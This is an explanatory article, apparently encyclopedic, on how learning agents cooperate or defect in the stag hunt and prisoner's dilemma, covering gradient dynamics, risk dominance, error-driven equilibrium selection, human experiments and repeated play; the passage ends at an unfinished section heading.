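# Cooperation between learning agents in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

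## The two games and how a learning agent plays them

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In each game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, without a binding agreement. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but they may still end up defecting. Game theorists call these mixed-motive games because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

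Social scientists and biologists have worked with the two games for decades. Researchers in artificial intelligence use them to study programs that learn from the results of their own actions and, more recently, to study language models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, built 1,535 written scenarios of AI risk, including 490 structured as a prisoner's dilemma and 317 as a stag hunt. They classify a race between rivals to build more capable systems as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

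Cooperation fails for different reasons in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, although the two games look much alike when written down. A measure that restores cooperation in one can have no effect in the other, or do harm.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the version of the story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police have arrested two bank robbers and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor makes both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences for possessing firearms. Staying silent is cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing is defecting.

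Each player can receive one of four payoffs. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting when the partner cooperates. R, the reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, is the payoff for cooperating when the partner defects. A prisoner's dilemma is any game with the ranking T > R > P > S. The table below is the running example and uses the same numbers as Affonso's test of language models. Each cell shows the payoff to the agent whose moves label the rows, and the same table gives the partner's payoffs with the roles swapped.

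| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Agent defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection gives the higher payoff either way, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperation. An agent can work this out from its own payoffs, without knowing anything about its partner. The partner faces the same choice, so if both players reason this way, both defect and get 1. If both had cooperated, each would have gotten 3.

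Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If both players are defecting, one who switches to cooperating lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

Many definitions add the condition 2R > T + S. Without it, two players who met repeatedly could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. In the running example, players who take turns average 2.5 a round and players who always cooperate get 3, so the condition holds.

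The same structure arises without crime, in any trade without enforcement. In the encyclopedia's second story, Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each prefers the other's colour but would most like to have both caps, and each must decide whether to hand over their own. Each does better by keeping their cap whatever the other does, yet both would rather swap than have both keep their own.

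Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy, wanted to find out whether people who played a game like the prisoner's dilemma would learn to reach the outcome now called a Nash equilibrium. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play a game with these incentives a hundred times, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. Flood published the work in a Rand report in 1952. The mathematician Albert Tucker invented the prison story to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. According to the encyclopedia, the name first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, though writers often credit it to Tucker.

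John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, pointed out in comments on a draft of Flood's report that a hundred rounds with the same partner are not a hundred separate tests of the one-round game. In one-shot play, which the payoff table describes, the players choose once and the game ends. In repeated play, the same two players meet again and remember earlier rounds, so each can respond to the other's defection later, and constant defection is no longer the only sensible strategy. How much this helps cooperation is a separate question.

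### The stag hunt

The stag hunt comes from a few lines in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters pursuing a deer all understood that each had to stay at his post, but if a hare ran past one of them, he would chase it without hesitation. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, notes that this leaves much open, including what a hare is worth and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays. The modern game adds the assumptions that a hunter can catch a hare alone but not a stag, and that he values a share of a stag well above a hare.

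Hunting stag is cooperating and hunting hare is defecting, so the same four letters can label the payoffs. Their ranking is now R > T ≥ P > S.

| Stag hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | T = 3 | P = 2 |

T is larger than P here because a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag has no competition for hares. Skyrms's own numbers give the hare hunter 3 either way, and he treats the small difference between T and P as harmless. Definitions vary on this point. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) requires T to be at least P, whereas the encyclopedia also allows games in which P is larger. The example above fits both definitions.

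Neither move dominates. Against a partner who hunts stag, the agent gets 4 for hunting stag and 3 for hunting hare; against a partner who hunts hare, it gets 0 for hunting stag and 2 for hunting hare. The best move is therefore to match the partner, so the game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is called payoff-dominant because both players get more in it. Hunting hare is safer because it guarantees at least 2. In this example, it is also the better choice against a partner equally likely to make either move, which makes the hare equilibrium risk-dominant.

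Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. If both row, they get where they want to go. If only one rows, his effort is wasted and he is worse off than if he hadn't rowed. So neither man is tempted to let the other do all the work, and each will row if he is confident enough that the other will.

Some game theorists think this makes the stag hunt the better model of cooperation in general. The encyclopedia cites Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore for the objection that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a true prisoner's dilemma, so the "problem" of getting rational players to reach it has no solution by construction. This is a strong objection to the hope that clear thinking alone will lead two self-interested players to cooperate in a single round. It is weaker against the study of learning agents, because their designers can change what an agent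 remembers and what it tries to maximise. The question is then which changes are enough to produce cooperation.

### Rewards, policies and gradient steps

In reinforcement learning, the standard method for training a program to act, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It does not usually reason through a payoff table. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a rule that takes the agent's situation and gives a probability for each available action. A one-shot game with two moves has only one situation, so a policy is a single number p, the probability that the agent cooperates.

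Learning methods fall into two broad families. A value-based learner, such as one that uses the algorithm Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-based learner changes its policy directly. It estimates the gradient, that is, how fast its expected reward would rise or fall if it changed p a little, and then moves p a short way in the direction that raises the reward:

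new p = old p + (step size) × (gradient)

If the step would take p below 0 or above 1, p stops at the limit.

The simplest way for an agent to deal with other learning agents in a game is to ignore that they are learning. An independent learner maximises its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call this a kind of bounded rationality, since neither agent reasons about how the other learns. The environment then keeps changing, because every time one agent improves its policy, the other agent's actions start to produce different results. Du and colleagues list this among the main difficulties of training several agents at once, and note that it hurts the performance of independent learners.

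Training also takes many rounds, so it can be confused with repeated play. Peysakhovich and Lerer distinguish the two. Their agents play the same game thousands of times, but earlier rounds can affect an agent's move only by changing its policy, so each round is still a one-shot game. A policy that answers defection with defection needs a memory of the partner's moves. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reports that agents without memory cannot maintain cooperation in its two test games. Memory makes cooperation possible in those games but does not make it likely, because constant defection by both players remains an equilibrium.

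### The direction of learning in each game

A short calculation shows where an independent learner without memory will go. Let the agent cooperate with probability p and its partner with probability q. The agent's expected reward is the average of the four payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

V = p × [qR + (1 − q)S] + (1 − p) × [qT + (1 − q)P]

The left bracket holds what cooperating is worth against this partner, and the right bracket what defecting is worth. When p rises by a small amount, the agent exchanges a little of the right bracket for a little of the left, so V changes at a rate equal to the difference between them:

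rate = q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P)

In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) derive this gradient for every game with two players and two moves. The line above is their formula written with T, R, P and S. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, the gradient is q(3 − 5) + (1 − q)(0 − 1) = −1 − q. In the running stag hunt example, it is q(4 − 3) + (1 − q)(0 − 2) = 3q − 2.

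| Partner's probability of cooperating (q) | Rate in the prisoner's dilemma | Rate in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 1/2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2/3 | −1.67 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | +1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the rate is negative for every value of q, so the agent always raises its expected reward by cooperating less. In the stag hunt, the rate is positive when q is above 2/3 and negative when q is below it. The agent therefore learns to hunt stag more often if its partner hunts stag more than two-thirds of the time, and learns to hunt hare if its partner hunts stag less often than that.

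Suppose two independent learners in the dilemma both start out cooperating with probability 0.9 and use a step size of 0.1. The rate is initially −1.9, so both probabilities fall to 0.71 on the first step, then to about 0.54, and reach zero on the seventh. Each learner's expected reward falls from 2.89 a round to 1, even though each step would have raised it if the other learner had not changed its probability.

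When the pair plays the stag hunt with the same step size, the outcome depends on where they start. If both start at 0.7, they climb slowly at first, to 0.71 and then 0.723, and reach certain cooperation, with a reward of 4, on the ninth step. If both start at 0.6, they fall to certain defection, with a reward of 2, also on the ninth step.

The two terms of the formula have names in the literature on social dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues call T > R greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P > S fear, the loss from being the only one to cooperate. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines them as the quantities T − R and P − S, and notes that they are differences between payoffs, not feelings. The rate is then minus the average of greed and fear, with greed weighted by the chance that the partner cooperates and fear by the chance that it defects. In the running dilemma greed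 is 2 and fear is 1, and both push the agent towards defection. In the stag hunt greed is −1, so a cooperating partner draws the agent towards cooperation, and only fear, at 2, pushes the other way. Because fear is larger in this stag hunt than in this dilemma, an agent that expects its partner to defect can be pushed more strongly towards defection in the stag hunt.

In the running dilemma, the pull towards defection grows as the partner becomes more cooperative, because greed exceeds fear. This does not happen in every prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues use one with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, in which greed and fear both equal 1 and the rate is −1 against any partner. The rate is negative in every prisoner's dilemma.

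Singh and colleagues proved more generally that when both players follow the gradient in very small steps, either their policies settle on a Nash equilibrium or their average payoffs still approach those of one. The policies can cycle forever only if the two players' incentives respond to each other in opposite directions, which cannot happen when both face the same payoff table. The policies therefore settle in both running examples. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learners reach the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, they reach one of the two described above, except from a vanishingly small set of starting points that lead to a third equilibrium, where both hunt stag with probability exactly 2/3 and the slightest disturbance moves them away.

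The calculation makes simplifications, some of which matter little. Singh and colleagues assume that each player can see the other's exact probabilities. A real agent sees only moves and has to estimate the rate, which adds noise to the path. Most modern agents adjust the parameters of a neural network that produces p instead of adjusting p itself. In the simplest case, this multiplies the rate by a positive factor, which does not change its sign. A value-based learner compares estimates of the same two brackets instead of computing a gradient, so the same sign determines which action it comes to prefer.

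Two of the formula's other assumptions matter far more: q stays fixed while the agent takes its step, and no move depends on the past. An agent that could influence its partner's future behaviour would face a different calculation. Most proposals for getting learners to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma drop one of these assumptions or change the payoffs.

The two games pose different practical problems for unmodified independent learners. Cooperation in the dilemma requires managing incentives. In the running example, a penalty of more than 2 on every defection would make the rate positive against any partner. Reassurance does not help, because convincing the agent that its partner will cooperate with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5 moves the rate from −1.5 to −1.9, and the agent learns to defect faster. In the stag hunt, the same reassurance moves the rate from −0.5 to +0.7, and the agent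 learns to cooperate with no change to the payoffs. The stag hunt tests whether the players can build trust. Skyrms shows that repetition can give a prisoner's dilemma the structure of a stag hunt, so the boundary between the two problems is not fixed.

### What two-move games leave out

Leibo and colleagues object that cooperation in life is rarely a single act, as it is in a payoff table. It takes time, comes in degrees, and describes a whole way of behaving more than any one action. People also see some of what the other person is starting to do before they commit themselves, and they seldom know everything about the situation.

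Researchers use Markov games to model interactions that unfold over many steps. A Markov game has a set of states, such as the possible positions of two agents on a grid. At each step every agent chooses an action, and these choices together determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, with two actions per player, are special cases with only one state. In larger games no action is labeled "cooperate", so the experimenter has to decide which policies count as cooperation.

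In a game called Gathering, Leibo and colleagues had two independent learners collect apples on a grid, with a reward of 1 per apple. An agent could also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits temporarily removed the rival from play. Hits earned no reward, so the only reason to fire was to have the apples to oneself. The researchers counted frequent firing as defection. Agents became aggressive when trained where apples grew back slowly and hits removed a rival for a long time, and they fired less when trained where apples were plentiful. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunted prey, and both were rewarded for a capture if they were both nearby.

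The researchers then treated whole policies as single moves, played cooperative and defecting policies against each other, and filled in a payoff table from the results. Both games produced tables with the payoff ranking of a prisoner's dilemma. Yet the researchers found a factor that encouraged cooperation in Gathering and discouraged it in Wolfpack. This makes it hard to predict the behaviour of learning agents from T, R, P and S alone, because the table records what finished policies earn against each other but not how hard each policy is to learn.

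If players in a prisoner's dilemma can also decline to play, for a payoff between P and R, defection no longer dominates, because declining is a better response to a defector. Adding players makes trust harder to establish. Skyrms takes an example from Hume, who thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but that a thousand could not, since each would have to rely on all the others.

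Both running examples are also symmetric, meaning that the players have the same moves and payoffs. Cobben and colleagues defend symmetric games because they isolate the choice to cooperate from differences in power or information, but concede that a regulator and a firm, for example, do not stand on equal terms. Their work also shows how loosely real situations fit the games. They had a language model sort 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks by which of six standard games each resembled. It judged that 604 of them involved strategic interaction between several parties, and matched each of those to three games on average. That average must be partly due to the instructions, which asked for an inclusive sorting. Even so, a written description of a risk often does not settle whether the parties face a prisoner's dilemma, where they lack the incentive to cooperate, or a stag hunt, where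 they lack only the confidence that others will.

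## Why learners in a stag hunt often settle for the hare

In the running stag hunt, an independent learner moves towards stag only if its partner hunts stag with a probability above 2/3. Setting the general gradient to zero and solving for q gives this threshold for any stag hunt, the critical belief p*:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

An agent expects more from hunting stag if it thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability above p*, and more from hunting hare if it thinks the probability is below p*. P − S is the fear term from the previous section, and R − T is the greed term with its sign reversed. In the running example, P − S = 2 and R − T = 1, so p* = 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3. The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold because defection dominates.

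### The price of hunting alone

S affects the threshold even though no player receives it in either equilibrium. If hunting the stag alone becomes more dangerous, S falls while R, T and P stay at 4, 3 and 2.

| Payoff for hunting stag alone (S) | p* | Share of starting points that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 0 | 2/3 | 22% |
| −1 | 3/4 | 12.5% |
| −2 | 4/5 | 8% |
| −4 | 6/7 | 4% |

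The last column is for two gradient learners like those in the previous section, each starting with a probability of hunting stag drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If their steps are small, they end up hunting stag when their starting probabilities average more than p*. In every row, each player would gain 2 by moving from the hare equilibrium to the stag equilibrium, but in the last row only about one pair in 25 reaches the stag equilibrium.

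T also affects p*. If a hare hunter in the running example earned 2 whatever the partner did, T would fall from 3 to 2 and p* from 2/3 to 1/2. The small difference between T and P can therefore determine where learners end up, even though it doesn't change whether the game is a stag hunt.

Peysakhovich and Lerer built a game, Coordinated Escalation, in which the penalty for being let down grows as the players cooperate. Two agents on a grid earn 1 point each when they step together onto a lit square, and the next square then lights up. If one agent steps off the path, the other receives a penalty proportional to the length of their streak, and the game ends. The reward for each step stays the same, so an agent must be surer of its partner to continue as the streak grows. If the penalty equals the length of the streak, an agent thinking only about the next step needs to be 50% sure of its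 partner after one step and 90% sure after nine. When the researchers raised the penalty, the learners coordinated less, but the decline was gradual because a pair can settle on a streak of any length.

### Risk dominance and where learning starts

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out risk dominance in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. In a symmetric game with two moves, the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant when p* is above one half. When p* is below one half, the stag equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Peysakhovich and Lerer state the reverse in a footnote, but this looks like a slip, because their own condition for hunting stag gives the direction used here.

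The risk-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin of attraction. Peysakhovich and Lerer explain why with a model in which each agent starts with an estimate of how likely its partner is to hunt stag, makes the best move given that estimate, and revises the estimate after seeing what the partner did. If both estimates start above p*, both agents hunt stag, and seeing this raises both estimates further. If both start below p*, both agents hunt hare and both estimates fall further. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on how fast each agent revises its estimate.

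In the running example, both estimates start above 2/3 in one-ninth of all possible cases, and both start below it in four-ninths. In the remaining four-ninths, one estimate starts above 2/3 and the other below, and the outcome depends on the learning rule, so the payoffs alone do not determine the size of the basins.

In large populations, too, the outcome depends on the starting point. In a Tanner Lecture, Skyrms considers people who meet at random and gradually adopt whatever works better. Defection takes over from any starting mix in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt either move can take over, depending on how many people hunt stag at the start.

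### Do rare errors favour the hare in the long run?

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) argues from three premises that small random errors eventually lead a population to stop hunting stag even if it began that way, so the starting point does not decide everything.

1. A finite population plays the same game over and over.
2. From one round to the next, the move that currently earns more becomes more common. Nobody plans ahead.
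3. In any round, players may also switch moves at random. Such errors are rare, but they never stop.

When errors are rare, the population spends nearly all its time with everyone hunting stag or everyone hunting hare. It leaves either state only when enough players err at the same time to move the share of stag hunters past p*. If p* is above one half, it takes fewer errors to switch from stag to hare than from hare to stag.

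Suppose ten hunters with p* = 2/3 each make the wrong move once in a hundred rounds and otherwise respond to the mix in the whole group. If all ten hunt stag, four simultaneous errors reduce the share of stag hunters to 60%, and the group switches to hare. This happens about once in 500,000 rounds. If all ten hunt hare, seven must err together to switch the group back, which happens about once in 860 billion rounds. Over a long enough time, the group spends more than a million rounds on hare for every round on stag. This ratio grows without limit as errors become rarer, so Mailath and colleagues predict the risk-dominant equilibrium. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, similarly found that when players know only part of what others have done and very rarely make mistakes, the population typically plays one equilibrium almost all the time.

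The argument is valid, but the change it predicts can take a very long time. With a hundred hunters instead of ten, the group leaves stag only after 34 simultaneous errors, and the average wait is more than 10⁴¹ rounds. Ellison (1993) made this objection precise in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* by studying how fast such populations change. He concluded that when anyone can meet anyone in a large population, its play over any finite period depends largely on its history.

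*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) reviews two further objections. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that the prediction depends on the kind of errors people make. Suppose that hunters in the group of ten err once in ten rounds when everyone hunts hare, perhaps because they are dissatisfied and try other things, but still once in a hundred when everyone hunts stag. The group then leaves hare about once in 110,000 rounds, more often than it leaves stag, and the prediction reverses. Kim and Wong object that adding a move no sensible player would choose can also change which equilibrium the model selects. Both objections matter for learning agents, whose errors come from an exploration schedule that a designer picked.

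The waiting-time objection is much weaker if agents meet only their neighbours. Suppose the hundred hunters stand in a circle and each responds only to the two beside them. A hunter with one neighbour hunting hare sees stag half the time, which is below the 2/3 threshold, and so switches to hare. Two adjacent errors are therefore enough to turn the whole circle to hare. The two hunters who erred stay with hare because each has the other as a neighbour, the hunters on either side of them switch, and hare spreads by two hunters a round. With an error rate of one in a hundred, two adjacent hunters somewhere in the circle err together about once in a hundred rounds, far more often than 34 hunters err at once. Stag cannot spread back in the same way, because a hunter with one stag neighbour and one hare neighbour still prefers hare.

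This effect is behind Ellison's second conclusion. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* contrasts large, mixed populations with small neighbourhoods, where errors and short-sighted replies may decide the outcome within a realistic time. Blume found a strong tendency towards the risk-dominant equilibrium even without errors, when players simply make the best reply to their neighbours. Local interaction therefore makes stag less likely when p* is above one half and more likely when it is below.

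### What people do

Experiments with people support part of this theory. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), subjects repeatedly played a three-player game with a payoff-dominant and a risk-dominant equilibrium. Subjects in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. This is probably because everyone in a fixed group responds to the same few people, whereas each neighbour on a circle also has to worry about someone further along.

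Larger groups can find it harder to coordinate, even when everyone plays with everyone. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested this in 1990 with a minimum-effort game, a stag hunt for many players. Each player pays for the effort they choose, and everyone's return depends on the lowest effort in the group. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and players all earn the most at the highest level. But play in these experiments tended to fall quickly to the lowest effort, where a player risks least.

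Groups find it hard to coordinate on high effort because each player has to be confident in every other. Suppose five players each choose an effort of 0 or 5, and a player's payoff is twice the lowest effort in the group minus the player's own effort. If all choose 5, each gains 5. If one chooses 0, the others lose 5 each. Choosing 5 is therefore worthwhile on average only if the chance that all four others do the same is at least one half. If they choose independently, a player has to be about 84% sure of each of them. With fifteen players and the same payoffs, a player has to be about 95% sure of each.

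Hunting stag is risky mainly because every player has to take part. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) give a formula for group stag hunts in which a smaller number of hunters is enough. A successful stag hunter gets 4, an unsuccessful one gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 2. With five players, a player again needs to be about 84% confident that each of the others will hunt stag if all five have to, but only about 39% confident if three are enough.

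Researchers have tried to separate the effects of risk and incentives in two-player experiments. In 2001, Battalio and co-authors studied the "optimisation premium", which is how much more a player earns from the better reply than from the worse one. Doubling every payoff in the running stag hunt example doubles this premium and leaves p* at 2/3. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* compares three stag hunts in a design that keeps the ratio of the two moves' riskiness constant, where riskiness is measured by the range of a move's payoffs. A larger premium had no effect on how often people chose each move, but choices shifted sharply when the experimenters changed the relative riskiness and kept the premium constant. Similarly, doubling the payoffs makes gradient learners learn twice as fast but does not change the direction of learning.

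Experience with similar games can lead people to stag. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) report that when subjects play a series of similar but not identical stag hunts, play converges to the payoff-dominant equilibrium once a convention emerges. This replicated a 2000 result by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio. It is evidence against treating risk dominance as a law of human behaviour, because people can apply a principle from one game to the next, which an independent learner trained on a single payoff table cannot do. Talking before play may also raise people's confidence in each other.

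### When exploration never finds the stag

A learning agent does not know that hunting stag together yields a high reward until it has done so by chance. This happens easily in the two-move game, where two agents choosing at random both hunt stag in a quarter of all rounds. It is harder in a Markov game, where both agents may have to reach the same place at the same moment.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this on a five-by-five grid with one stag and two plants worth 1 point each. Agents that stepped onto the stag together gained 5 points each, but an agent that met it alone received a penalty. If each agent were equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, an agent that met the stag would have its partner there only one time in 25. With any penalty above about 0.2 points, the agent would then lose points on average when it met the stag, so it would learn to avoid the stag long before it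 learned to hunt it.

In the actual game, the stag walked towards the nearest agent, so the agent it chased tended to meet it alone early in training. In a version where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it, because they were very unlikely to step on it together by chance.

Exploration can also help agents learn to cooperate, as the researchers' Harvest game shows. A young plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it, and a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents. Cooperating meant waiting for plants to mature, at the risk that the partner would pick them first. But agents moving at random often came across mature plants, especially if plants spent much of their lives mature. Changing how long plants stayed young changed how easily agents learned to wait, even though it affected only the rewards from random behaviour and not the payoffs of either equilibrium.

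One proposed remedy is to make learners optimistic. Liviu Panait, Karl Tuyls and Sean Luke, among others, studied "lenient" learners, which ignore some of a move's bad results while their partners are still learning. In the simplest version, an agent tries a move several times and learns only from the best result.

In the running stag hunt, against a partner who moves at random, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5, so an ordinary learner turns to hare. If the agent counts only the better of two tries, stag averages 3 and hare 2.75, so the agent turns to stag. This lowers the partner's critical probability from 0.67 to 0.42, and counting the best of three tries lowers it to 0.31.

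In the prisoner's dilemma, a lenient learner still defects, because the best result of defecting is 5 and the best result of cooperating is 3. Leniency can also lower an agent's earnings in the stag hunt. If the partner will keep hunting stag only half the time, an agent that overlooks its failed hunts continues to earn 2 a round on average, when hare would earn 2.5. Leniency therefore makes most sense early in training, when a partner's failure to hunt stag is probably exploration.

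Leniency changes how the agent learns from its rewards. Giving the agent a share of its partner's reward changes the rewards themselves and can also lower the threshold. A shield could work against both remedies if it treated every approach to the stag as unsafe.

### Learners that dislike losses

People's aversion to losses might be expected to push them towards hare. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, people judge a result as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated such players in a stag hunt with payoffs R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, p* is 1/2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

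In principle, loss aversion could make players either more or less willing to hunt stag, depending on which payoff they treat as normal. The simulated players weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and each additional unit of gain or loss matters slightly less to them. If we leave out the theory's adjustment of probabilities, a player who treats the mutual-hare payoff of 1 as normal needs to be about 73% sure that the partner will hunt stag before doing the same. A player used to the joint-hunt payoff of 3 needs to be only about 44% sure, because settling for hare also feels like a loss.

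Waldner and colleagues compared three types of player. The plain learner, their stand-in for an AI agent, used Q-learning on the rewards themselves. The "learning human" also used Q-learning, but applied prospect theory when choosing, kept a running estimate of how often its partner made each move, and stored a separate value for every combination of the two players' moves. The "aware human" knew the payoff table and did not learn. It chose the move that would serve it best if its partner then made the best reply. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds, and the study tested three rules for setting the reference point used in prospect theory. The table gives the results for players without memory of earlier rounds.

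| Pairing | Reference: own recent payoffs | Reference: partner's recent payoffs | Reference: own value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain learners | Hare | Hare | Hare |
| Plain learner and learning human | Stag | Stag | Hare |
| Two learning humans | Stag | Stag | Each move about half the time |
| Any pairing with an aware human | Stag | Stag | Stag |

Prospect theory explains little of the bottom row. An aware human assumes that its partner will make the same choice it does, so it compares a payoff of 3 for stag with 1 for hare and hunts stag however much it dislikes losses. A learner paired with it therefore has a partner that always hunts stag, and only has to learn that stag is the better reply.

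Loss aversion probably had little effect on the results in the middle rows, although they look at first as if it helped. Waldner and colleagues checked how often prospect theory changed a player's choice, and in the stag hunt without memory the highest average rate was about 0.4% of decisions. The learning human's beliefs are a likelier explanation. A plain learner's estimate for stag mixes the value of the joint hunt with every early round in which its partner was exploring, whereas the learning human stores the value of the joint hunt separately from the chance that it will happen. The experiment had no learner with beliefs but without loss aversion, so it cannot separate the two effects.

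Risk dominance cannot explain why two plain learners chose hare either, since p* was exactly one half. When the researchers let players remember the last two rounds, most pairings again reached stag, but two plain learners ended up making each move about half the time. Waldner and colleagues interpret this as the game's third equilibrium, in which both players mix their moves. But that equilibrium is unstable under gradient learning, and the players in their study choose partly at random whenever their estimates for the two moves are nearly equal. The plain learners' estimates were equal in these runs, so the even split may come from this tie-breaking rule.

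## How repetition makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma

Repetition can make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma because a player who defects now may receive lower payoffs later. In a single round, even a player who is confident that its partner will cooperate does better by defecting.

In the usual model of repeated play, another round follows each round with probability w. The game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, which is two rounds when w = 0.5 and ten when w = 0.9. Each player tries to maximise their total payoff over the whole game.

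*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when players know the number of rounds, and that cooperation becomes feasible when they do not. Suppose both players know they will play exactly a hundred rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both defect there. Nothing they do in round 99 can then change round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

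### When Tit for Tat is a best reply to itself

The strategy Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won both of the early computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. Knight, Campbell and colleagues found in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) that it still wins a reconstruction of the second tournament.

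Two Tit for Tat players cooperate in every round, so each expects R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). To see whether any strategy does better against Tit for Tat, it is enough to check always defecting and alternating between defecting and cooperating, because Tit for Tat's next move depends only on the other player's last move. If cooperating is the best first move, a player who cooperates faces the same situation in the next round, so cooperating is best again. If defecting is the best first move, Tit for Tat will defect in the next round. The player can then either keep defecting or cooperate once, which restores the first situation, where defecting is best again.

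Permanent defection earns T once and P in every later round. Cooperation does at least as well if

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), which gives w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example this is 2/4, or 1/2. Alternating earns T, S, T, S and so on, for a total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Cooperation does at least as well as this if

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 in the running example. Tit for Tat is a best reply to itself only when w meets both conditions, so the game must last at least three rounds on average. At w = 0.6, for instance, cooperating with Tit for Tat earns 7.5 and permanent defection earns 6.5, but alternating earns about 7.8. Tit for Tat deters permanent defection there, but one round of retaliation is too small a price to deter a player who defects, pays it, and defects again.

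### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

Many other strategies can also support cooperation. The general result is the folk theorem, which *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* cites as the basis for cooperation through reciprocity. If the game is likely enough to continue, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as each player's average payoff is higher than the most they could get against a hostile partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, a hostile partner can hold a player down to P by always defecting. To sustain the pattern, both players follow it, and if either departs from it, the other defects from then on.

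The folk theorem's weakness is that it allows so many equilibria. Suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. Their average payoffs per round are 1.5 and 4, yet this is an equilibrium at w = 0.9. The constant cooperator is most tempted to defect just before a round of mutual cooperation, but even then it expects about 15.8 from continuing and only 14 from defecting and being punished. Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium, at any value of w, so the theorem shows only that self-interested players can cooperate.

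*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* examines how common cooperative strategies are among those that respond to the partner's last few moves. It reports that when the cost of cooperating is small compared with its benefit, strategies that stabilise cooperation take up more of the strategy space than those that stabilise defection, and their relative share grows with the length of memory. Trial and error that starts from random strategies is then more likely to land near a cooperative one. Even if players are likely to find such strategies, they still have to arrive at the same equilibrium.

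### The repeated dilemma as a stag hunt

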